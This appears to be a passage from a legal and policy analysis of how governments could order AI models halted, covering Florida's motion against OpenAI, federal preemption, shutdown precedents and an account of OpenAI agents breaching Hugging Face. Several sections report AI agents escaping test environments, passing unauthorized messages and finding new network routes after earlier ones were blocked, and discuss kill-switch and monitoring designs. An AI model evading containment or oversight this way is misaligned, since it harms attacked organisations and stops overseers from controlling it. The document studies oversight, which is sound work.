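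The order implied that the administration would need other legal grounds. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states, and listed interference with interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal regulations among the possible arguments. In April 2026 the department joined a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, an argument that would not help a developer resist an ordinary safety order. The December order also threatened states with the loss of some federal broadband money. That threat might persuade a governor to back down, but OpenAI could not use it as a defense in court.

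Only Congress can settle the matter, and its members have had trouble agreeing. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. A House bill introduced that September, the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, would suspend many state limits on AI for a period of years. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development but not create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. According to the Journal, lawmakers were still deciding how to respond by late October.

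Florida's motion involves both child protection, which the administration would leave to the states, and frontier model development, which it most wants to take away from them. The December order said that the proposed federal law should not override state rules protecting children, but the administration thinks no single state should be able to halt the development of a frontier model.

OpenAI could also invoke two older federal statutes. The federal law on children's online privacy overrides inconsistent state liability, though a federal appeals court in California has allowed state claims that enforce the same duties. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from many state claims over what other people post, but it applies poorly to ChatGPT because OpenAI's own software writes the answers. Neither statute covers the safety of training, so a preemption defense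 against the first request would be weak unless Congress passed a new law.

### Neither California nor New York created a power to halt

The two best-known state laws on advanced AI would not have given Uthmeier what he wants. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office. The attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act gives no official the power to order a model shut down. California's general law on unfair competition might let a judge enjoin a violation, but the judge would probably order the developer to publish the missing plan.

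New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has a similar structure, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a court could have enforced that ban with an injunction. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced the ban with duties closer to California's.

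California had also considered a tougher law, the 2024 bill SB 1047. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and would have let the attorney general seek an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

The states with frontier AI laws therefore have better access to information than Florida does, but no specific power to act on it. A California or New York official who read an alarming incident report would have to go to court under a general law, as Uthmeier has in Florida.

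### Whether a state may regulate a laboratory in another state

A developer trains one model for the whole country, so a state that blocks its training blocks it for everyone. OpenAI could argue that this violates the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state interference with interstate trade. Entergy invoked the clause against Vermont.

The main precedent is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Almost all the pork eaten there comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa and North Carolina would pay most of the cost of changing their barns. The producers argued that the law was invalid because its main practical effect was outside California.

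All nine justices rejected that argument. They saw no general rule against state laws that change how companies behave elsewhere, as long as the state does not discriminate against outsiders. The producers also argued that the burden on trade outweighed the law's benefits. They lost on that point five to four, and the majority disagreed about why. Some thought judges have no sensible way to weigh the cost of pork against animal welfare. Others thought the producers had not shown a substantial enough burden.

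*Ross* would help a state that orders a developer not to offer a dangerous model to the state's residents. The developer could comply by withdrawing the model from that state, just as a farmer could stop selling pork in California. An online company can usually estimate which state a user is in, although Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in June.

Florida's first request goes further than the California law in *Ross*, which banned the sale in California of pork from pigs raised in small pens but let Iowa farmers keep raising pigs that way. Florida wants to stop OpenAI from developing a model even if it is never offered in Florida. The Court in *Ross* distinguished *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), in which Illinois had claimed power over share purchases that took place entirely in other states. OpenAI will argue that Florida is likewise claiming power over training in California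 or Texas. Florida's best answer is that escaped agents can reach computers anywhere, so the danger is not confined to the state where the training takes place. That argument is reasonable, but every state could make it, and courts in fifty states might then require different safeguards from OpenAI.

Tom's Hardware notes that the provision Florida cites makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", and doubts that it applies outside Florida. This wording is a problem for Uthmeier but may not defeat his request, because a court with power over a company can sometimes order it to act elsewhere and fine it for refusing. But other states' courts would not have to enforce a temporary order as they would a final judgment, so Florida would have to rely mainly on fines and on OpenAI's wish to keep its Florida customers. Altman, a California resident, disputes that the Florida court has power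 over him personally.

Florida could reduce this risk by issuing a narrower order. It could bar OpenAI from releasing in Florida any new model trained without independent approval, which would resemble the pork law. Since Florida has millions of ChatGPT users, such an order would probably also put some pressure on OpenAI to change how it trains its models.

### Whether an order to stop a model restricts speech

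Florida's six requests raise different free speech questions. A state may punish false advertising and require factual warnings, though a company may object if the state makes it repeat a disputed opinion at every login. The ban on first-person language is the most vulnerable to a challenge because it would control the wording of ChatGPT's answers. If a court treats those answers as protected speech, Florida would have to justify the ban under a demanding test.

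Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In the Character.AI case, the judge said in 2025 that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that such output was speech. The company settled early in 2026, before an appeals court could decide. A widow suing OpenAI over the Florida State shooting told a federal court in October that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Users also have a right to receive information, and OpenAI could invoke that right even if its software has none of its own.

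Two Supreme Court cases about nuisance closures suggest how judges might approach a halt to AI development. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), Minnesota used its nuisance law to shut down a scandal sheet that attacked local officials. The Court struck down the order because it suppressed future publication. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986), New York wanted to close an adult bookstore because customers were engaging in prostitution there. The Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent the closure, since the state was responding to illegal conduct unrelated to the sale of books.

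A halt ordered because agents break into other companies' computers is much closer to the bookstore case, since the danger comes from what the agents do, regardless of what they might later write for a customer. Florida also argues that a new model would give teenagers harmful advice. That is an objection to what the model might tell them, so *Near* is much more relevant to it. Because Florida makes both arguments in the same motion, OpenAI could describe the whole request as censorship. A motion limited to security would be easier to defend.

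Florida's record in similar cases is mixed. In August 2025 a federal judge refused to order Snapchat to comply with a Florida law keeping children off certain social media, because he thought the law was probably unconstitutional (Bloomberg Government, *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court*, 2025). Trade groups also won an injunction against the law, but Florida recently got it reversed, the Hindustan Times reports. The law targets features such as infinite scrolling, which may have helped Florida present it as regulation of a product's design.

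Judges sometimes act without examining the speech question. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to suspend the account of a man accused of stalking his former girlfriend. The judge did not address OpenAI's objection that this was government action against speech, according to *Big Tech Takes a Surprising Stand for Free Speech* in the newsletter The Gold Report, which cites law professor Eugene Volokh's account of the hearing. The order was temporary and covered one account, so it is weak evidence of how a court would treat a halt that affects everyone.

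### Foreign affairs

The federal government might also claim that slowing an American developer would help China and so interfere with foreign policy. The foreign policy objection succeeded against Michigan's Line 5 order when both Canada and the United States told the judge that the order conflicted with their policies. A wish to win a technological race is much less specific than those conflicts. If such a wish were enough, the president could block state regulation of nearly any important industry by calling the industry strategic.

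The foreign-affairs objection would become stronger if the United States made an agreement with other countries about how to test or halt advanced models. A state's own conditions could then conflict with that agreement, as California's law on Holocaust-era insurance conflicted with an earlier US commitment. For now, a state that acts because of break-ins or harm to its residents should be in a better position than Montana, whose TikTok ban was openly directed at a foreign government.

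### Waiting too long to sue

A developer with a good constitutional argument can still be denied temporary relief if it asks too late. xAI asked at the last minute for an order blocking a Minnesota law, and the court refused, counting the delay against it. A company that says it cannot survive a few weeks under a law has to explain why it waited until just before the law took effect to seek relief.

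The Eighth Circuit had applied the same reasoning in 2025 to another Minnesota law, which restricts AI-generated deepfakes before elections. A state legislator who shared political videos waited sixteen months after the law passed before asking for an injunction. The court held that the delay undermined her claim of irreparable harm, so it did not have to decide whether the law violated free speech.

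This matters most for laws with a future start date, such as New York's. A company that receives an emergency order with a few hours' notice has not delayed, but it can still hurt its case by waiting weeks to respond.

Delay can also weaken a state's case. Florida accused OpenAI of endangering children on June 1 but did not ask for a temporary injunction until 119 days later. OpenAI can ask why the need became urgent only in September. Florida has a good answer about model development, since most of the incidents it cites came to light only that month, but a weaker one about age checks. If the judge accepts that Florida does not have to prove irreparable harm, the delay will matter less.

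### One state order under two federal regimes

Suppose a state passes a law that lets its technology commissioner suspend an AI model for up to 30 days if there is strong evidence of serious danger. The commissioner learns that a company's agents have twice broken out of their test environment and entered hospital networks. The company is based outside the state and earns $10 million a day from the model, 6 percent of it in the state. The commissioner orders the company to stop offering the model there within 24 hours, until an independent laboratory confirms that the problem is fixed. The company asks a federal judge for a restraining order.

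At first, no federal statute covers AI safety. The company cites the December 2025 executive order, but the judge explains that it is not a law and does not bind the state. The commerce argument is weak after *Ross* because the state's order covers only service inside the state and would treat a local company the same way. The free speech argument has some merit, but the commissioner acted because of break-ins. The company stands to lose $600,000 a day, or $18 million over the 30 days. That loss may count as irreparable because the company, like Entergy, could not recover the money from the state. Even so, the judge would probably leave the state's order in force because the company is unlikely to win.

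The order survives, but it does little to reduce the danger. Suppose the agents have a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of causing a fatal hospital failure somewhere in the country, and the risk is proportional to use. Over 90 days, the chance of at least one such failure is about 8.6 percent. Removing the model from one state with 6 percent of its use, even for the whole 90 days, lowers that chance only to about 8.1 percent. The state's own hospitals also remain exposed to agents running elsewhere. A local suspension works much better against a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to the person using it.

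The commissioner could try to protect the hospitals by ordering the company to stop running and training the model everywhere. That would address the danger, but it would also give the company its best Commerce Clause argument. A judge might well block the out-of-state part of the order and leave the local suspension in place.

Now suppose Congress has passed a law saying that no state may enforce any requirement concerning the safety of AI models. The law directs a federal office to receive incident reports and publish voluntary standards, but gives it no power to stop anything. The commissioner issues the same order on the same evidence. The company cites one sentence of the federal statute, and the judge blocks the order within days without having to decide whether the agents are dangerous.

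The commissioner then calls the federal office, which can add her report to its files. The Commerce Department might restrict foreign users under export law, but Americans could keep using the model. The Federal Trade Commission could ask a judge to stop an unfair or deceptive practice, but it would have to treat a threat to hospitals as a consumer-protection case, which might take weeks to prepare. No official would have clear authority to order a prompt halt. The company could continue until someone won a lawsuit or Congress passed another law.

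The nuclear and pipeline statutes do not leave this gap. Courts held that these statutes barred Vermont and Michigan from closing a facility on safety grounds, but both statutes let a federal regulator close it. Those regulators may be too cautious about using this power, and a state that disagrees with them has little recourse.

Developers have a fair argument for a single national rule. Fifty commissioners could make contradictory demands, and a mistaken order in one large state could disrupt a service that people in other states depend on. Congress could address that concern without creating the gap by preempting state orders only if there is a working federal power to halt a model. It could also let a state issue a short emergency order that expires once a federal official has reviewed the evidence and made a decision. The company would then face one final decision-maker, and the hospitals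 would have some protection during the review.

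## What decided the cases, and how an AI shutdown order would fare

A Florida judge has yet to rule on the state's request to halt model development at OpenAI, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. Until courts decide more cases like it, the best guide to how an AI shutdown order would fare is how earlier orders fared, most of them against physical facilities. Looking only at the final judgments can mislead, because who wins in court doesn't always determine whether a facility keeps running. RWE never ran its Biblis reactors again, even though it won its case. Barsebäck 1 ran well past its original closing date, although Sydkraft lost its challenge.

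### The orders side by side

The table shows the time from each order to the first ruling on whether the order could stand or take effect. For Vermont Yankee, the time is measured from the lawsuit because the legislature had acted nearly five years earlier.

| Target | Who issued the order, and on what authority | Time to first ruling | Whether the activity continued meanwhile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
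| Vermont Yankee reactor | Vermont legislature, by statute | About 90 days | Yes | Blocked for good |
| Line 5 pipeline | Michigan officials, under property law and an easement | About 5 years | Yes | Blocked, appeal pending |
| Reserve Mining ore plant | Federal judge, under pollution law | 2 days | Yes, after two days shut | Upheld without the immediate closure |
| Gulf drilling, May 2010 | Interior Secretary, under the offshore leasing statute | 25 days | No | Blocked, then replaced by an order no court ruled on |
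| Biblis reactors | Hesse's environment ministry, under the Atomic Energy Act | 712 days, though a lawsuit suspended the order after 14 | No | Held unlawful, reactors never restarted |
| Barsebäck 1 reactor | Swedish government, under a 1997 law | 98 days | Yes | Upheld |
| Two US mines, 1990 | Federal inspectors, under the Mine Act | About a year, from a review commission | Not in the area the order covered | Thrown out |
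| Boeing 737 MAX | FAA, by emergency order | No challenge | No | Lifted after 20 months, once repairs were ready |
| TikTok | Congress, by statute | 226 days | Yes, apart from some hours | Upheld, then not enforced |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department, by export directive | No known challenge | No | Full access back after 19 days |
| Anthropic's federal and contractor business | President and defense secretary, by social media orders and section 3252 | 27 days | Yes for the public, restricted for agencies and contractors | Blocked by permanent injunction |
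| Claude in Pentagon work | Defense secretary, under section 4713 | 36 days | Yes for everyone else | Upheld, rehearing request pending |

These disputes are instructive examples, not a random sample, so they don't show how often courts block shutdown orders. The list probably exaggerates how often owners resist, because a dispute that reaches an appeals court leaves a long written record, while an owner who obeys an inspector and fixes the fault leaves very little.

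### Four different outcomes

The Vermont Yankee case is the clearest example of courts permanently blocking an order. Vermont never enforced the two Acts, and the reactor ran until its owner chose to close it. Courts have also blocked Michigan's Line 5 notice and the federal boycott of Anthropic, although an appeals court could still restore the notice.

At Barsebäck and Reserve Mining, courts delayed the closure but later upheld an order to stop. Sydkraft, which owned Barsebäck, gained more than a year from the litigation, and Reserve expected to gain almost six years.

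RWE and the two mine operators obeyed the closure orders and later won in court. Their victories may have helped other owners, but the ruling on RWE's Biblis plant came almost two years after the closure, when parliament had already shut the reactors permanently. Similarly, a judge found the first Gulf drilling moratorium probably unlawful, but the drilling companies' rigs stayed idle.

Nobody is known to have challenged the 737 MAX grounding or the June export directive in court, but that does not prove either order was lawful. Boeing itself had recommended the grounding, and Anthropic faced huge penalties if it disobeyed and had little hope of a quick ruling.

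The TikTok law and the section 4713 designation do not fit any of these groups, because courts upheld them without delaying them first. TikTok kept operating because the president chose not to enforce the law.

These differences matter when someone cites an old case in an argument about AI. The Biblis reactors were off the whole time, though a developer might cite the case to show that courts restrain hasty closures. In Reserve Mining, which a regulator might cite as a victory for precaution, the company kept dumping its waste into the lake for years.

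### What best explains the results

The best predictor of whether an activity continued is whether the government needed a court ruling to make its order binding. Michigan needed a ruling and did not get it, so Enbridge kept pumping. Mine operators, airlines and Anthropic were bound as soon as their orders arrived, so they would have broken the law by carrying on. Vermont and Congress set closing dates far enough ahead for the courts to rule first.

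Biblis and the Gulf are partial exceptions. RWE and the drilling companies had a legal right to resume, at least for a few weeks, but officials had threatened another order and restarting would have been expensive. An AI company could put a model back online cheaply and quickly, perhaps within minutes of winning an injunction, so the threat of a second order would probably deter it less.

Vermont lost and Michigan is losing because both states acted on a subject that federal law largely reserves to the national government. This preemption argument does not help against a federal order. For now it is also weak against a state's AI order, because Congress has passed no AI safety law that could displace such an order.

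The fit between the evidence and the order's scope mattered most when an official or agency issued the order. The FAA grounded one aircraft model after it had crashed twice in similar ways. By contrast, the Interior Department stopped every deepwater rig without explaining what they had in common, and Hesse closed Biblis without naming a defect there. Judge Lin found the same mismatch when the Pentagon cited a fear of sabotage to justify a boycott of Anthropic's unrelated business. Legislatures have more freedom, as the TikTok law and Germany's nuclear phase-out showed.

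Courts have been less consistent about whose harm counts as irreparable. The Eighth Circuit kept the Silver Bay plant open because it could count the jobs there but could not count the future cancers. Two courts gave Anthropic opposite answers within two weeks, with Judge Lin focusing on its loss of free speech and the D.C. Circuit on its loss of money.

Losses that look temporary can also last. Perez cites research on the Gulf moratorium that found that deepwater permits fell about 71 percent, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The spill and the stricter rules that followed probably caused some of these losses, but Judge Feldman had reason to take the companies' warnings seriously.

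### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez provides the closest thing to a count for AI. He started with the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses, which in May 2026 contained 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his classification rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. After he excluded cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

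In 972 of those incidents, about 80 percent, nothing interrupted the system. The other 241 stopped in these ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from an agency or executive official | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical cutoff | 32 |

Governments therefore account for 99 stops, or about 8 percent of all incidents. For example, California's motor vehicle department suspended the permit of the driverless-car company Pony.ai in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. The data also include the FAA's grounding of the 737 MAX.

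These figures do not show how often judges obstruct shutdown orders, because Perez recorded what stopped each system. If an agency ordered a halt but a judge suspended the order and the system kept running, the incident would count as "no stop", just like one in which no official acted.

Perez also asked what could have stopped the system in each of the 972 incidents. In 340, someone had a way to stop it and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but he classified 506 as lacking the legal authority and 126 as lacking the technology. If he is right, harm usually continues because nobody has the power to order a shutdown, so there is no order for a court to delay.

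That conclusion depends heavily on one coding rule. When people spread deepfakes and similar material through online platforms, Perez's rules classify the missing element as legal, on the ground that there was no duty to take the material down. Claude cited that rule in its reasoning for 331 of the 506 cases. Someone who thinks the real problem is the lack of reliable detection software would classify many of those 331 as technical.

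The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Technology was the missing element in 30 of the 35 agentic cases where a stop was possible but absent. Most of those involved vehicles and robots, and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about systems like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. They still suggest that a new legal power may accomplish little unless developers must also build a working way to stop their systems.

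The method has other limits. In about 80 percent of the incidents, Claude and Codex agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent. Perez settled disagreements with rules he had fixed in advance and judged many of the hardest cases himself. When he checked 24 cases chosen for their difficulty, on which the models had agreed, he changed their answer in five. The database also leaves out most dangers that someone quietly prevented, so it probably understates how often people stop AI systems in time.

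### One model, three orders

Suppose a company sells an AI model that businesses use to run software agents. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, officials receive good evidence that some of these agents have broken into the computers of two water utilities. The company disputes the evidence and wants to keep the model running. The intervals in the timetable below come from the real cases where possible.

In one version, a state attorney general has to act under general consumer-protection and nuisance law, as Florida's did. Her lawyers prepare the case in two days, which is very fast. She files on Wednesday morning, and at noon the company moves the case to federal court. The state judge can then do nothing, so the attorney general asks the federal judge for a restraining order and gets it at noon on Friday, 99 hours after the evidence arrived. The order stops the company from serving customers in her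 state for 14 days. If the federal judge had first decided which court should hear the case, as happened in Florida, the attorney general might have waited about ten weeks.

In another version, the Commerce Department uses its power over exports, spending Monday drafting a directive and sending it at 5 p.m. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply in June, and this scenario assumes the same deadline. The model goes offline at 6:30 p.m., less than ten hours after the evidence arrived. But the directive covers only foreign users. If the company has learned from Anthropic's experience and checks its customers' nationality, it can keep the model running for Americans, including whoever controls the agents in the water utilities.

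In the last version, Congress has passed the AI Kill Switch Act as introduced. The Secretary of Homeland Security finds that the agents are pursuing a goal their developer did not intend, and orders a complete halt at 5 p.m. The company has already had to build the means to comply, and the model is off for everyone by 6:30.

| Time after the evidence arrives | State lawsuit | Export directive | AI Kill Switch Act |
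|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 hours | Model running | Off, at least for foreign users | Off |
| 2 days | State sues, and the company moves the case | Company sues | Company asks the Secretary to reconsider |
| 4 days | Off in one state | Judge refuses a restraining order | Off |
| 7 days | Off in one state | Off, at least for foreign users | Secretary refuses |
| 18–19 days | Injunction hearing | Injunction ruling | Appeal pending |
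| 36 days | Depends on the injunction | Depends on the injunction | Appeals court rules on a stay |

The estimate of a ruling on day 19 assumes that the judge takes 17 days, as Judge Lin did. Fable 5 was back worldwide by day 19 of the June halt, so a halt of that length could end before a court ruled. The 36-day figure is how long the D.C. Circuit took to refuse a stay of the Pentagon's designation. A court can act much faster when it thinks an order is plainly wrong, and it might suspend an order for a few days while it reads the filings.

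The purpose-built law is therefore no faster than the borrowed one. Its advantages are that it covers American users, makes clear to the company which power the government is using, and requires some answer within a week. The official who issued the order gives that answer, so the company has little protection if the official is mistaken or hostile.

### The Hugging Face intrusion on the same clock

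An emergency of this kind could realistically last three days. OpenAI dates its agents' compromise of Hugging Face's systems to July 11–13, 2026. If officials had known the source on the first morning, either federal order could have stopped the intrusion that evening. The state's restraining order would have come two days after the intrusion ended.

In July, however, nobody knew at first who should receive a shutdown order. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it could attribute the attack only to an autonomous AI agent system. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. About ten days passed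 between the attack and OpenAI's confirmation to Hugging Face, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

An order to OpenAI could not have come before July 20, a week after the compromise ended, so even a statute that took effect in one minute would have been too late. To stop this kind of incident, a government needs to learn about it sooner, which depends on monitoring and reporting. Perez notes that California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's deadline will be 72 hours. These reporting duties help only after the developer has noticed an incident.

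A developer that does notice a problem can move faster than a court. On July 19 OpenAI's staff began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours after an alert. But staff must also judge that a run needs to be stopped. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, another alert had led OpenAI's staff to agents using an internal software service to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. According to OpenAI, the staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

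An order against a deployed model might also have missed the source of most of the activity, an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

### Where the comparison with facilities breaks down

A developer can usually restart a model much more easily than an operator can restart a reactor or an ore plant, because model weights do not corrode or need refueling. That weakens the developer's claim that a short halt would do irreparable harm.

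A halt of a few weeks may nevertheless cost a developer more than it would cost a power company, because models become outdated quickly. If a model leads its market for six months, a 19-day halt takes up about a tenth of that lead, compared with less than 0.3 percent of a reactor's twenty-year license renewal. Customers who switch to a competitor during the halt may not come back, and a judge would have to decide whether that is an ordinary business loss or a permanent one.

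Copies also make it hard to verify that an AI shutdown order has been obeyed. An inspector can visit a mine to see whether anyone is working, but a company can copy a model's weights to another server, and customers may hold their own copies, as the Pentagon does with Claude. The Federal Trade Commission faced this problem in 2021, when it ordered the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. As Perez explains, the order relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them, because an outsider cannot readily confirm that no copy survives.

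Perez lists six places where someone might stop an agentic system: the model, its connections to other tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the computer chips, and the power supply. Different firms often control them. If a developer turns off the model, other computers may still carry out instructions that an agent has already sent. If a customer shuts down the agent's program, someone can start it again elsewhere. Enbridge controlled every valve it needed to stop Line 5, but a court order to one AI company may not stop the whole system.

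Unlike a nuclear plant or a pipeline, an AI system might try to get around an order. Among the 1,213 incidents, Perez found only two in which a system resisted a stop. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco. In the other, a chatbot kept inserting the same political subject into its answers after its operators tried to correct it. Neither looks much like deliberate resistance. The agents in July are a more worrying precedent, because they found a new way to communicate and reach the internet after OpenAI had blocked an earlier one.

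Customers may depend on a model in ways that make a sudden halt dangerous. An airline could replace a grounded 737 MAX with another plane or cancel the flight, but a hospital that uses an AI system to assign beds may have no staff left who can do it as quickly by hand. A judge could reasonably order a staged shutdown so that these customers can finish urgent tasks and switch to a backup. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI, which would reduce the problem in advance.

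Without such a rule, the more hospitals depend on a developer's model, the stronger the developer's argument in court that closure would harm the public. Judge Lord complained that Reserve was using its workers as hostages, and a regulator could make the same complaint about a developer that sold its model to hospitals without making sure they had a fallback.

### Who holds the evidence

Scientists could sample the air and water at Silver Bay for themselves, and inspectors can measure methane in a mine. But the most important evidence about an AI system is usually on the developer's computers, in records of what the system did and the results of tests the developer designed.

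After the July intrusion, OpenAI asked two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own report describes unauthorized messages between agents as early as May. Most of the warning signs therefore fell outside the period the reviewers were asked to examine, and a judge relying on their analysis might not see them.

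OpenAI was more open than the law required, and its technical report includes facts that embarrass the company. But the report came out on August 26, 37 days after OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes how the company was still promising a report on July 24 without giving a date. A judge who had to decide that week whether to suspend a shutdown order would have relied mainly on whatever OpenAI chose to disclose or the court compelled it to produce.

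The government can also withhold evidence. In June it told Anthropic about the Fable jailbreak only orally and published nothing. A useful review procedure would require both sides to produce their records quickly, while protecting material that could help an attacker. Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators inside AI laboratories could help, since they would already know the system when a dispute began. For now that arrangement is voluntary, and a judge might not be able to call on them.

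### Speed and the risk of a bad order

People who want a stronger power to halt AI argue that courts are too slow. Reserve expected to keep dumping for almost six years after a judge ordered it to stop. Line 5 is still operating after more than five years of litigation. AI agents got into Hugging Face's systems and copied private code within three days, and future AI systems may do more damage in less time.

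Opponents answer that officials make mistakes and sometimes abuse their powers. Hesse closed two reactors without finding a defect in either, and mine inspectors issued orders that reviewers later threw out. The boycott of Anthropic is the most serious example. Without Judge Lin's injunction, the defense secretary could have punished the company for its public criticism.

The history only partly supports the complaint about speed. Long delays occurred where the government needed a court's help or where judges suspended the order. In the Line 5 dispute, much of the delay came from deciding which court should hear the case. Review did not slow the 737 MAX grounding or the mine closures, because those orders took effect before review. A legislature can therefore keep judicial review without making a shutdown wait for it.

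The opponents' examples also have a weakness, because court review often came too late to help the owner. RWE waited almost two years for a ruling, and the June directive ended without one. A right to sue does little for a developer if the halt ends or its customers leave before a judge rules.

An order that takes effect at once, with independent review within days, would largely answer both complaints. It is harder to say what the reviewer should do if the evidence is still unclear, as it probably will be a few days after an AI incident. If the government must prove a substantial danger, as the Eighth Circuit required for an immediate closure, it will often fail because the developer holds the evidence. But if an unresolved suspicion is enough to keep the order in force, no developer could ever reopen, because nobody can show that a model is completely safe.

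One reasonable compromise would require the government to first identify a specific problem, such as a documented break-in. The developer, which has better access to the facts, would then have to show that it had fixed the cause. Anthropic did roughly this in June to get Fable back online. The FAA used a similar approach for the 737 MAX, although it took twenty months. Officials could keep finding new faults, leaving the developer shut down, so the reviewer would need the power to decide that a repair is good enough.

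Written reasons are an especially useful safeguard against retaliation. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic largely because officials had recorded their anger at the company, and a law that let officials keep their reasons secret would hide such evidence. Perez proposes that every emergency order give reasons, state the conditions for resuming operations, and expire after a short period unless officials renew it on fresh evidence.

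Some researchers would go much further and eliminate the delay. Perez describes proposals for AI chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their authorization. The government would no longer have to issue an order or persuade a judge, and the developer would have to sue to start again. This would stop a dangerous model very quickly. It would also let an official close a company by not renewing the authorization, much as Vermont's legislature could have closed Vermont Yankee by failing to vote, and judges would have no written decision to examine.
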